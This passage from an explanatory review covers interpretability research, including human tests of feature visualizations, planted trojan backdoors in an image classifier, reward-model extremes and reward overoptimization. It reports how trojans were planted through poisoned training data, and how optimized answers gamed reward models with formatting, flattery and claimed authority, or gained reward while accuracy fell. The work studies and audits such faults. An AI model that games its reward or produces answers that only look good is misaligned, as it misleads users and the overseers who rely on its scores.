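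Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the test on two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs. The strongly activating ones now came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the images at the sides were synthetic. It also fell sharply when they were real photographs, and it fell further when the test photographs came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. The harder test would be unfair if the most extreme photographs formed a separate group with different content. The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, which is evidence against this.

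These results fit Oikarinen and Weng's finding that lower activations are hard to predict from the top ones. A person who has seen a unit's extremes can recognize other extremes, but has learned much less about the photographs just below them. Geirhos and colleagues compared activity layer by layer and found that the network processes synthetic images differently from photographs until its last layers, which may partly explain why synthetic images do worse than real ones.

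### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

We can know that a photograph excites a unit without knowing which part of it does. Synthetic images might be more useful for finding that part. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always show the rest of the face too, but a synthetic image can show eyes alone if the unit responds only to eyes.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with photographs that strongly activated a unit. They made two copies of each photograph and covered part of each copy with a plain square, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw the two copies next to nine images that strongly activated the unit, but none from the low end of its activation range, and had to choose the copy that still activated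 the unit more.

Participants were right 68% of the time with synthetic images. They were right 66% to 67% of the time with real photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important region. Participants who saw none of these images were right 60% of the time, so the images helped a little, but synthetic ones had no clear advantage. Some rules that ignore the unit do almost as well. For example, choosing the copy that shows more of the main object is right about 63% of the time.

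Careless participants probably don't explain the low scores, since the two researchers who led the study took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better. The square may have contributed to the low scores, because its size was fixed and it could cover only half of the relevant feature or a lot of irrelevant background. People tended to score higher when the two copies differed more in activation, so an intervention that removed exactly one feature might have shown a larger benefit.

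### Pointing at a feature and naming it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They studied features from sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic picture made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heat maps showing where it was active in each photograph. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In a separate task, participants described the feature in words.

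The clicks scored well above chance for every model, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is a click on the most active point. The median score was 86 for a transformer trained as an ordinary classifier, while the four general-purpose models of about the same size scored between 71 and 80. Features that were active in a small region tended to be easier to locate and describe. A network's accuracy on ImageNet did not predict how easy its features were to interpret, but a comparison of only six networks could easily miss a moderate relationship.

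Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about features of DINOv2, the model for which their clicks scored lowest and their descriptions agreed least. A picture can thus give people a clear but wrong idea of a feature. The study doesn't show how much of the participants' success came from the synthetic pictures, because they all also saw photographs and heat maps.

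The units in these studies were all internal. A class logit, by contrast, has a name, and someone who knows that it stands for "lion" can already tell its top photographs from its bottom ones. A test of a class logit should therefore compare people shown its extreme inputs with people told only the class name, and it should use harder photographs, such as two lions with different scores. The test by Fel and colleagues comes closest, and it found that MACO's pictures helped people predict class scores.

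### Planting a fault and looking for it

Researchers can also test a method on a model when they already know what it should have learned. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* applied activation maximization to a model that predicts brain responses. The optimized images became coarser and more complex through the successive stages of visual processing from V1 to V4, as neuroscientists would expect. This is encouraging, but people who know what the images should show may be too quick to see it.

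Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, avoided this problem by testing people who did not know the answer. The researchers planted 12 trojans, each a known false association between a trigger and an unrelated class, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They did this by retraining the network on data in which one in 3,000 or one in 1,500 images was altered or mislabelled for each trojan. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 points.

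A patch trojan responds to a small picture pasted into the image, a style trojan to the texture and colours of the whole image, and a natural-feature trojan to an object already in the photograph. The table shows how often each type of trigger worked and whether any method helped people find it, in this study or in a later competition.

| Type | Example of trigger and class | Trigger worked | Found by people |
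|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley, "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% | All four |
| Style | Elephant skin, "ice cream" | 82% to 100% | None |
| Natural feature | Fork, "cicada" | 31% to 43% | All four |

The study tested seven existing methods for synthesizing images and two new ones. Each method produced ten pictures per trojan, and 100 people tried to pick the right trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time on average. They did better when shown the pictures from all nine methods together, but the difference was not statistically significant.

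Four of the seven existing methods were versions of feature visualization. Two of these maximized the logit of the trojan's target class and differed mainly in how they represented the image. One builds the image from waves, as in the 2017 method, and was among the worst of all nine methods. The other uses a small network to compute each pixel's colour from its position, and was among the four best. So when one of these pictures fails to show a trojan, the search may have missed information that the logit contains. The remaining two visualized ten internal neurons that strongly affect the target class. They were less effective, probably because several neurons together detect a trigger and many of the ten respond to other things.

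The other three leading methods looked for a patch that changes the classifier's answer when pasted into other images, rather than maximizing a logit on a blank image. Two used an image generator to make the patch. The third, SNAFUE, started with a synthetic patch, then replaced it with real images that produce similar activity in the network, which makes the result easier to describe.

These methods can find triggers without any photographs that contain them, which a ranking of existing photographs cannot do. Casper and colleagues also tested 16 methods that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier. The test images contained the triggers, but most of the 16 were barely better than a simple edge detector at locating the patch.

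### Why the highest score can hide a trojan

An image that maximizes the "cicada" logit will mostly show a cicada, because a cicada's own features raise that logit the most. A fork, the trojan's trigger, also raises it, but adding one makes the network classify only 31% of photographs as cicadas. Replacing the cicada's wings with a fork would not increase the logit, so the trojan may leave no visible trace in the image.

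*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition that followed, in which one team observed this problem. The team's method, Prototype Generation, normally maximizes the logit, which they found hid trojans behind the features of the real class. They switched to a different objective and rewarded variety among the pictures, but the natural features still tended to dominate. Two other teams penalized pictures that resembled the target class, which leaves more room for a trigger.

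The competition set two tasks. The first was to help people find the original 12 trojans. A team that fine-tuned a generator to make misleading patches beat the earlier record of 49%. Style trojans remained hidden, either because current methods can't represent a style well or because people can't recognize one from the pictures. In the second task, the teams had to guess the triggers of four secret trojans in the same network, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, knowing only the target classes.

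| Entry | What it does | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Finds real images that work as misleading patches | 1 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Optimizes pixels, with weak constraints | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | Optimizes a patch, then redraws it with a diffusion model | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Ranks words by how strongly they affect the class | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Trains a generator to make misleading patches | 4 of 4 |

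The two entries that found all four triggers also compared the network with a normal one. TextCAVs, for example, looked for words that mattered to the altered network but not to an ordinary ImageNet network. The comparison filters out features of the real class, but it works only if a comparable network without the fault exists. It would not help find the association between graffiti and freight cars, because different ImageNet classifiers all learned it from the same photographs.

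An auditor usually has a harder task in other ways too. The methods in these tests started from the target class, whereas a real auditor doesn't know which of a thousand classes has a fault. For trojans that work on only one kind of image, such as a strawberry that makes the network label a red wolf "goose", the patch methods were also given the kind of image to start from. The survey was easier because it was multiple choice. Casper and colleagues note that planted trojans may not resemble every kind of natural fault. According to the 2023 study, networks also tend to learn trojans especially strongly, so finding them may be much easier than finding ordinary bugs. Success on this benchmark therefore shows that a method can reveal something true about a network, but not how often it will.

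### Images on which two classifiers disagree

Two classifiers can both give their highest scores for "lion" to good pictures of lions and still disagree about which other images are lions. To find such disagreements, Reznik and colleagues searched for the extremes of a score that combines two classifiers. They used four adversarially trained classifiers. For each image, they picked two of the four and assigned them different classes, such as "lion" for classifier $f$ and "race car" for classifier $g$. The search then maximized

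$$\log f(\text{lion}\mid x)+\log g(\text{race car}\mid x)$$

This sum is close to zero, its maximum, only if each classifier is nearly certain of its own assigned class.

The images came from BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. An evolutionary search varied the generator's 128 random inputs and the proportions of the two classes in the mix. The search needed no gradients, so it would also work with a classifier that can only be queried over the internet. A cap on the overall size of the random inputs kept them close to those that BigGAN receives in training. The researchers ran the search for every ordered pair of eight classes with all six pairs of classifiers and kept three images for each combination, which gave 1,008 images. Ten of the 60 participants judged each image.

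Each classifier matched individual participants' choices only about half the time on the images made to expose it. The majority choice of the other nine people who saw the same image matched 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Ambiguous images cannot explain this gap, because the four classifiers matched participants' answers only 45% to 55% of the time even when all ten agreed, and did no better when participants said they were certain.

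The average over each pair of classifiers had to be 50%, but a single classifier could have done much better at the expense of the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who chose according to one classifier's probabilities and were about as inconsistent as real people. That classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated choices. Real participants did not consistently side with either classifier in any of the six pairs, so all four classifiers had serious errors.

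### A recognizable image with the wrong label

In a hypothetical series of images that changes gradually from a race car at 0 to a lion at 1, people switch their label from "race car" to "lion" at 0.5, classifier A at 0.3 and classifier B at 0.7. They all agree about the ordinary race cars and lions near the two ends, where the scores are also highest. Between 0.3 and 0.7, A labels the images "lion" and B labels them "race car", so each classifier matches people on half of these images, B below 0.5 and A above it. People may easily recognize the image at 0.4 as a race car, yet A labels it a lion, and does so confidently if its probability for "lion" rises steeply at 0.3.

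Training can leave such errors in place because few training photographs show anything between a race car and a lion. Adversarial training constrains a classifier's answers only on images very close to a training photograph, which for these classifiers meant that no pixel value could change by more than 4 of the 255 steps between black and white. On images that differ more than this, the training objective does not directly determine where one class ends and the next begins. This may also explain why, among 17 other robust classifiers, accuracy under attack was not significantly linked to agreement with people.

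Recognizable images matter for this test because a classifier learns to tell lions from race cars, not to tell either from static. In earlier work on smaller images, a search that changed pixels directly often produced unrecognizable images when both classifiers were robust. A confident label for such an image is odd, but it is little evidence about the boundary between lions and race cars. If people consistently see a lion in an image that the classifier labels "race car", the boundary is in the wrong place by the standard the training labels were meant to express.

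### What selecting for disagreement leaves out

The search selected for the classifiers' errors, so the figures of about 50% do not estimate how often they are wrong about ordinary photographs. On images made to expose other classifiers, the same four matched people's choices between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time, which is much better but still well below the agreement among people. A large part of each classifier's failure is therefore specific to that classifier.

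The search also misses mistakes that both classifiers make. If both label every wall with graffiti "freight car", they will never disagree about such a wall. Participants had to choose between two labels, so someone who saw neither a lion nor a race car still had to pick one. Their confidence ratings only partly solve this problem, because a person can be certain that something looks more like a lion without thinking that it is one. Some of the images looked unnatural, and mixtures of two classes are unusual inputs for BigGAN, so the test covers regions that ordinary photographs may rarely reach.

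*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six networks with the same architecture but different training predicted 864 participants' judgements of how different two faces look. No network was significantly better than another on random pairs of computer-generated faces seen from the front, but clear differences appeared on pairs chosen to make the networks disagree. Networks trained on real photographs, for instance, did better than those trained for the same task on artificial faces.

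When the faces had varied poses, even random pairs revealed some differences between the networks. All of these persisted with the selected pairs, and one gap between two networks became more than four times as large. The selected frontal pairs also widened the gap between the best network and the level that human agreement would allow. Guo and colleagues' results give some support for using such images to rank models, but the size of a model's errors on them is little guide to its performance on ordinary inputs.

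### An intervention on ordinary inputs

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, defines the usefulness of an explanation by how much it improves people's predictions on new examples:

$$\text{usefulness}=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{with explanation})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{without})$$

In the test with covered photographs, participants who saw synthetic images were right 68% of the time. This was 18 percentage points above chance but only 8 points above the comparison group, which saw no explanation. The comparison group should receive everything except the explanation, so in a test of a class logit, it should be given the class name.

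A more direct way to test a particular hypothesis is to change one thing in ordinary inputs and measure the score. For example, if a picture suggests that arms raise the dumbbell score, someone could take 100 randomly chosen photographs of people holding dumbbells, edit out the arms, and record the change in margin. If the margin falls in 90 of them, but in only 50 after a control edit, arms affect the score. The effect may still matter little in practice if the typical fall is 0.3 and the typical margin is 6. If the classifier's answer changes for 30 of the 100, the effect is serious, and the true rate for such photographs is probably between 22% and 40%.

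The photographs should be new as well as random, because a hypothesis will fit the images that suggested it. If several hypotheses came from the same picture, researchers should report all of them, including those that failed. If they test 20 false hypotheses and the test wrongly confirms 5% of false hypotheses, one will pass on average.

If the lowest-scoring images for "dumbbell" all show water, one can add water to the background of ordinary dumbbell photographs and see whether the score falls. Hesse and colleagues did something similar with their pasted patches, using random patches as a control to measure how much of the fall came from pasting anything at all.

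Editing an image can also make it unlike the training data. If a grey square covers a feature, for example, the classifier might respond to the square's sharp edges. This is less likely if different kinds of edit give the same result, or if unedited photographs with and without the feature show the same difference.

A hypothesis can fail this test and still hold for other inputs. If removing arms from 100 photographs doesn't change the score, the arm in Google's picture might raise it only when the dumbbell is hard to make out, as it is in a search that starts from noise. Removing arms from photographs in which the dumbbell is half hidden would test this.

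## Extremes of a score that is used as a goal

A misleading extreme does more damage when a system acts to maximize the score than when a researcher misreads a classifier's highest-scoring input. The researcher's mistake can be corrected by a test on ordinary photographs, but the system produces the extreme as its output. Maximizing the score can also make errors common that are too rare to matter in ordinary use. Suppose a scoring model greatly overrates one in every 10,000 of a chatbot's possible answers. If the chatbot writes a single answer, the chance that it is overrated is 0.01%. If the chatbot writes 10,000 answers and returns the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one is overrated is 63%, and the chatbot would probably return an overrated answer in that case.

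Many developers train chatbots against a score of this kind. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which answer is better, and use the choices to train a reward model. The reward model scores an answer by predicting how much people will prefer it. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores.

### A two-class classifier for pairs of answers

If two answers A and B have the rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a person prefers A:

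$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

This is the softmax formula for two classes, "A is better" and "B is better". The network scores each answer separately, so the two rewards come from different inputs, unlike the two logits of an ordinary classifier.

The overall level of rewards is arbitrary, as with softmax logits, so a reward of 5 can be interpreted only by comparing it with other rewards. In the study described next, the average reward for the same prompt was −30 in one model and +17 in another.

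Both ends of the scale could be informative, since answers at the top should beat almost any other and answers at the bottom should lose to almost any other. But people reject answers for many reasons, so the answers at the bottom need not share a single theme. Training also covers only the kinds of answer the developers collected, so the reward for a very different answer depends on how the network extrapolates.

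### Every possible one-token answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which gave them the true extremes within that set. They tested ten publicly available reward models that did well on the RewardBench benchmark, all built from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and Gemma about 256,000, including pieces of words, emoji and fragments of computer code. Allowing two-token answers would raise Gemma's total to about 65 billion.

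The table gives examples from both ends for four of the models.

| Reward model | Near the top | Near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | love, felicity, wonder, hope | words for murder and rape, slurs, "pathologist" |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | freedom, love, life, opportunity | code fragments, "jihadists", "homosexuals" |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | love, life, "subjective", "InterruptedException" | words for violent crimes, "Hitler" |
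| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | love, joy, potential, connection | "assaulted", slurs, "airlines", "semesters" |

The highest-scoring tokens are mostly sensible, even though most of the vocabulary would make no sense as an answer. A form of "love" scored highest in eight of the ten models, and "life" and "freedom" scored highest in the other two. But in GRM-Llama3-8B, the second-highest score went to an end-of-text marker, which amounts to a blank answer, and the name of a programming error was in the top 20.

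The lowest-scoring answers varied more between models than the highest-scoring ones. One developer trained the two smallest models in the table on the same preference data, yet the lowest-scoring answers are mostly words for violence in one and mostly code in the other. QRM-Gemma-2-27B had the best benchmark result of the ten but still ranked "airlines" and "semesters" among its 20 worst answers. In all ten models, the scores had a longer tail at the high end than at the low end, though only slightly in one. A reward model therefore tends to separate its best answers from the rest more clearly than it separates its worst.

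### Asking for the worst thing

Replacing "greatest" with "best" hardly changed the rankings. If the reward measured only how good the named thing is, asking for the worst thing ever would reverse them. Many words did move this way, but many other tokens scored low on both questions. A few scored high on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

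The bottom of a single ranking thus mixes wrong answers to the question with tokens that are poor answers to almost any question. Asking the opposite question as well helps to separate them, because "despair" is a good answer to the opposite question, while a fragment of code is a bad answer to both.

Christian and colleagues found that common words also tended to get higher rewards, in all ten models for "best" and in seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain the result for "best", and after adjusting for sentiment it remained significant in only two models. For "worst", the adjustment raised the number to eight. People's preferences might explain some of this, but the reward models may also have kept some of the language models' tendency to favour frequent words.

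### Low scores for groups of people

Several reward models gave some of their lowest scores to words for groups of people. GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score of all the tokens. The study compared the rewards with human choices from a website where visitors pick which of two items they rank higher. About 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 items. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, but the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average.

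The visitors are not a representative sample, but that alone could hardly explain a gap this large. Christian and colleagues suspect that identity groups appear disproportionately often in answers that raters rejected as harmful, so a group's name lowers the reward by itself. The name would then be a spurious feature at the low end, but they did not check this against the training data. However, a separate search for short low-scoring answers found "Jews" for both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. If the reward model treated the group as bad, it should have given the name a high score as an answer to the "worst" question. The low scores on both suggest that the model penalizes any mention of the group. A chatbot trained on such a reward could learn to avoid mentioning the group even where it is relevant.

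Reward models agree with the visitors less at the extremes of the ranking, especially at the low end. Based on the average correlation between their rankings, and leaving ties aside, a reward model and the visitors order about 64% of pairs of items the same way. Two reward models agree on about 78% of pairs. Agreement with the visitors falls to about 60% among the visitors' 100 highest items and to 54%, which is close to chance, among their 100 lowest. Some fall is unavoidable because items at one end of a ranking are hard to put in order, but this affects both ends. The visitors' lowest item was the Holocaust, and most of the reward models ranked it much higher.

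### Longer answers

For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an optimizer that swaps tokens step by step to raise or lower the reward, though it isn't guaranteed to find the true extreme. They ran it on GRM-Gemma2-2B, where "LOVE" on its own scores 4.6. Adding the asterisks that mark bold text raised the score to 9.0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference implies that 99% of people would prefer the version with asterisks, which is hard to believe.

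For "What is the best thing ever?", the highest-scoring long answer praised "authentic Love" and ended with "Cheers friend!". One of the best answers to the "worst" question began with "PHD HERE" and ended with "This famous response WINS!". Anyone can recognize the warmth and the claims to authority in these answers, but nobody writes like this. In this respect, they resemble the pictures made with adversarially trained classifiers. Many other high-scoring answers contained emoji or stressed that the question is subjective.

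At the low end, the optimizer produced long strings of code fragments for both questions, with scores around −16. One of these searches started from a list of the best single tokens, such as "love" and "hope". Since the results are much the same for both questions, they contain little information about what people value.

### Where the extremes come from

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by asking why "freedom" scores highest in one reward model and "love" in another. They tested ten reward models with 54 versions of the question, half of them negative. Models built from Llama ranked words about achievement and independence higher than models built from Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships lower. The negative questions reversed this pattern. On average, the Gemma models' top ten tokens included five about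 relationships and none about achievement or independence. The Llama models' top ten included 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement or independence.

The group then trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Reducing it substantially took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Even then, reward models built from a third language model, Qwen, differed from both. The word at the top of a reward model's ranking may therefore reflect the text its language model learned from, as well as the choices of the people who compared answers.

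The same gap appears without any reward model. Reversing the formula for staying near the data lets us treat the difference between two language models' log-probabilities as a reward that would turn one model into the other. At first, the extremes of this difference were junk tokens that neither model would write, because a ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous, as with the two bell curves. When the researchers weighted each difference by the token's probability, "Freedom" ranked first at the Llama end, and "Love" ranked second at the Gemma end, after a formatting mark.

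### When more optimization makes answers worse

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to track the true quality of the answers.

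They optimized in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, while reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights to raise the average reward. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and the original language model, the gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

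where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the method. In both cases, the true quality rises and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. With best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d=a/2b$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of quality on average, so average quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, where pushing a measure to extremes leads to situations in which its usual link with the goal no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training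 data, the proxy may keep rewarding longer answers after the extra length stops helping.

A small example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) produces the same curve. A language model gives two ordinary answers with a probability of 49% each and a rare one with a probability of 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward $r$ is 60% quality and 40% a spurious score, which we set to 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the others. The rewards are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. In the original distribution, reward and quality have a correlation of 0.82, so the reward looks good. The table shows what happens when we multiply the probabilities by $e^{\beta r}$ and normalize them.

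| β | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Rare answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimization helps because it mostly chooses between the two ordinary answers, which the reward ranks correctly. Strong optimization finds the rare answer, and quality begins to fall. Someone who sees only the average reward cannot tell when this happens.

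Larger proxies and more data both weakened the effect in the 2022 experiments, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. A penalty on the KL divergence worked no better than stopping the optimization early. All these experiments used a gold model in place of people, so the results leave out any errors people make when comparing answers.

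### Newer measurements

Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Some methods train a language model directly on people's choices, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with quality judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length did not fix the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

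*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes theoretical work in which quality can rise and then fall, but it can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the answers whose reward is too high are also the ones that optimization favours. A reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer does no harm.

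Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much true quality one can gain from a given amount of data. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the largest KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

The reasoning is that optimization amounts to picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The expected best of $m$ draws grows only as the square root of $\log m$, and $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ answers. Some of the data goes unused if $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, and the data can't reliably guide the extra optimization if $K$ is much larger. Ten times as much data justifies raising $K$ by only about 2.3.

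They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they chose the best $n$ up to 8,192. With noise-free labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, though a plain logarithm did almost as well for the smallest proxy. If the gain were exactly proportional to the formula, 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%.

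The formula describes the peak, and finding the peak required the gold model. It gives little information about how bad answers get beyond the peak. In the theory, answers outside the comparison data are average in quality, but the concern with extremal Goodhart is that optimization finds answers much worse than average.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a model on legal reasoning raised the reward while accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model lost 141 correct answers and gained four. Its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, so they looked more like a lawyer's work as they became less reliable. Accuracy on a smaller set had already dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% by step 45 of 476. The KL divergence recorded at step 45 was only 0.007, but such logs often average over tokens. If this one did, the divergence for a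 whole answer would be much larger.

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the chatbot changes and retrain the reward model on them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows over-optimization, but that each round brings a smaller gain. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning predicts a similar pattern. Splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final quality, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two.

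### The dispute over faces

The same question arises in a debate about whether AI systems could learn human values. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) responded to the claim that values are fragile, meaning that a goal missing one component could lead to a terrible future. A goal without boredom might favour repeating one perfect moment forever. Grace replied that faces are fragile too, because a face without a nose no longer looks normal, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. People make that kind of mistake when they draw a face, or write down their values, from memory.

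Grace concluded that if a system learned her values as well as existing systems have learned faces, it might carry them out better than she does. The match would not have to be perfect, since people's values also differ, and more data should improve it. She made an exception for systems that only pretend to have the intended goal, whose real goals could be almost anything.

Critics replied that a face generator produces typical faces, whereas an agent with a goal looks for the outcome that scores highest. Someone who wants an excellent essay has little use for the most typical one. A learned measure of essay quality therefore has to be accurate for the essay it rates highest, which is much harder than being accurate for ordinary essays. A defender of the analogy pointed out that a generator's most probable random input gives a normal face. The critics answered that this face is the centre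 of the distribution of faces, not the image with the highest score for "face".

Ordinary image classifiers support the critics because their extreme inputs look like static, but adversarially trained classifiers have recognizable extremes, so learning a concept from examples does not inevitably produce static. The one-token rankings are also mixed evidence. Each of the ten models gave its highest reward to something many people value, but a list of single tokens offers few chances to mislead a reward model, and the longer answers were already stranger.

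The critics had two further objections. First, people can judge a picture of a face at a glance, but a plan can look good to everyone who evaluates it and still have bad consequences. A system trained on those judgements would learn to produce plans that look good. Second, a generator that makes one grotesque face in a million is excellent, but one disastrous decision in a million may be too many for a system that controls something important.

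Defenders of the analogy answered that Grace had made a narrower claim. She argued that learning from many examples doesn't leave out important parts of a complicated concept, which had seemed much less certain before deep learning. A learned concept may not need to withstand every possible search, because bad extremes might be so rare that only a deliberate search for errors would find them. The experiments on over-optimization are evidence against this, because best-of-$n$ sampling only picks from answers that the language model would write anyway, and it still reached the point where quality fell.

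### Staying near realistic outcomes

The defenders' best reply is that a sensible system would limit its search. Just as a generative prior keeps a search for images realistic, a model of plausible plans could restrict a search for good outcomes to plans that are plausible. The system would then use a learned measure of outcomes to choose good plans from that set.

The critics accept that this works for faces, but argue that it sacrifices quality to keep outputs typical. Faces are common in photographs, so staying near the data loses little quality, but the best outcomes of an ambitious plan may be unlike anything that has happened before. Suppose a language model would write a brilliant answer once in a million attempts. Making it write that answer every time requires allowing a KL divergence of $\log 1{,}000{,}000$, or 13.8. The same limit also allows any terrible answer that is equally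 rare, so only the score can be used to distinguish the two.

A thought experiment about surgery illustrates the trade-off. A system has seen surgeons cut out tumours with scalpels and knows how many cancer cells were left after each operation. A laser might leave fewer, and so would dissolving the patient in acid. Requiring other outcomes, such as survival, to match past operations rules out the acid and permits the laser. But if the requirement is too strict, the system has to keep using the scalpel, and even a looser requirement may keep pain at its usual level.

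Defenders reply that the boundary can move. A system could try plans slightly beyond what it knows, learn from the results, and retrain both its model of plausible plans and its measure of quality. People also manage to plan things that nobody has done before. Evidence on repeated retraining suggests that this helps, with diminishing returns. But somebody must be able to judge the results of each step, so the objection about plans that only look good still applies.

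### Predictions that would separate the two sides

Researchers could test one critic's prediction by training an image generator on photographs that contain no faces, then steering it with a face classifier. The critic expects that getting good faces would be very difficult or impossible, and that most attempts would look nightmarish. If the faces turned out well, a score could lead a search to good results outside the training data, and typical results would be easier to get than the critics believe.

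Plug & Play Generative Networks gives mixed evidence, since it succeeded with hotel rooms but failed with giraffes, and the hotel rooms may have been new combinations of familiar parts. A proper test with faces would therefore have to remove statues, paintings, masks and animal faces as well, or at least report how the result changes as they are removed.

As with the giraffes, a failure could come from the generator rather than the classifier. One could check this by searching for the generator input that best reproduces a real photograph of a face. If the generator can closely reproduce the photograph but the classifier scores a grotesque image higher, the score is at fault. If it cannot, the experiment shows a limit of the generator. Repeating the test with an adversarially trained classifier would show whether a more reliable score helps.

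Grace's side also predicts that learned values get closer to the real ones with more data. In the measurements on reward models, extra comparisons did help, but slowly. One could test the prediction directly by steering a generator towards "face" more and more strongly and asking people to rate the pictures at each step. If the ratings peaked and then fell, one could repeat the test with classifiers trained on ten and a hundred times as many photographs. It would support Grace's argument if the peak moved steadily towards stronger steering and the fall beyond it became gentler. If the classifiers became more accurate on ordinary photographs but the fall remained just as steep, that would support the critics.
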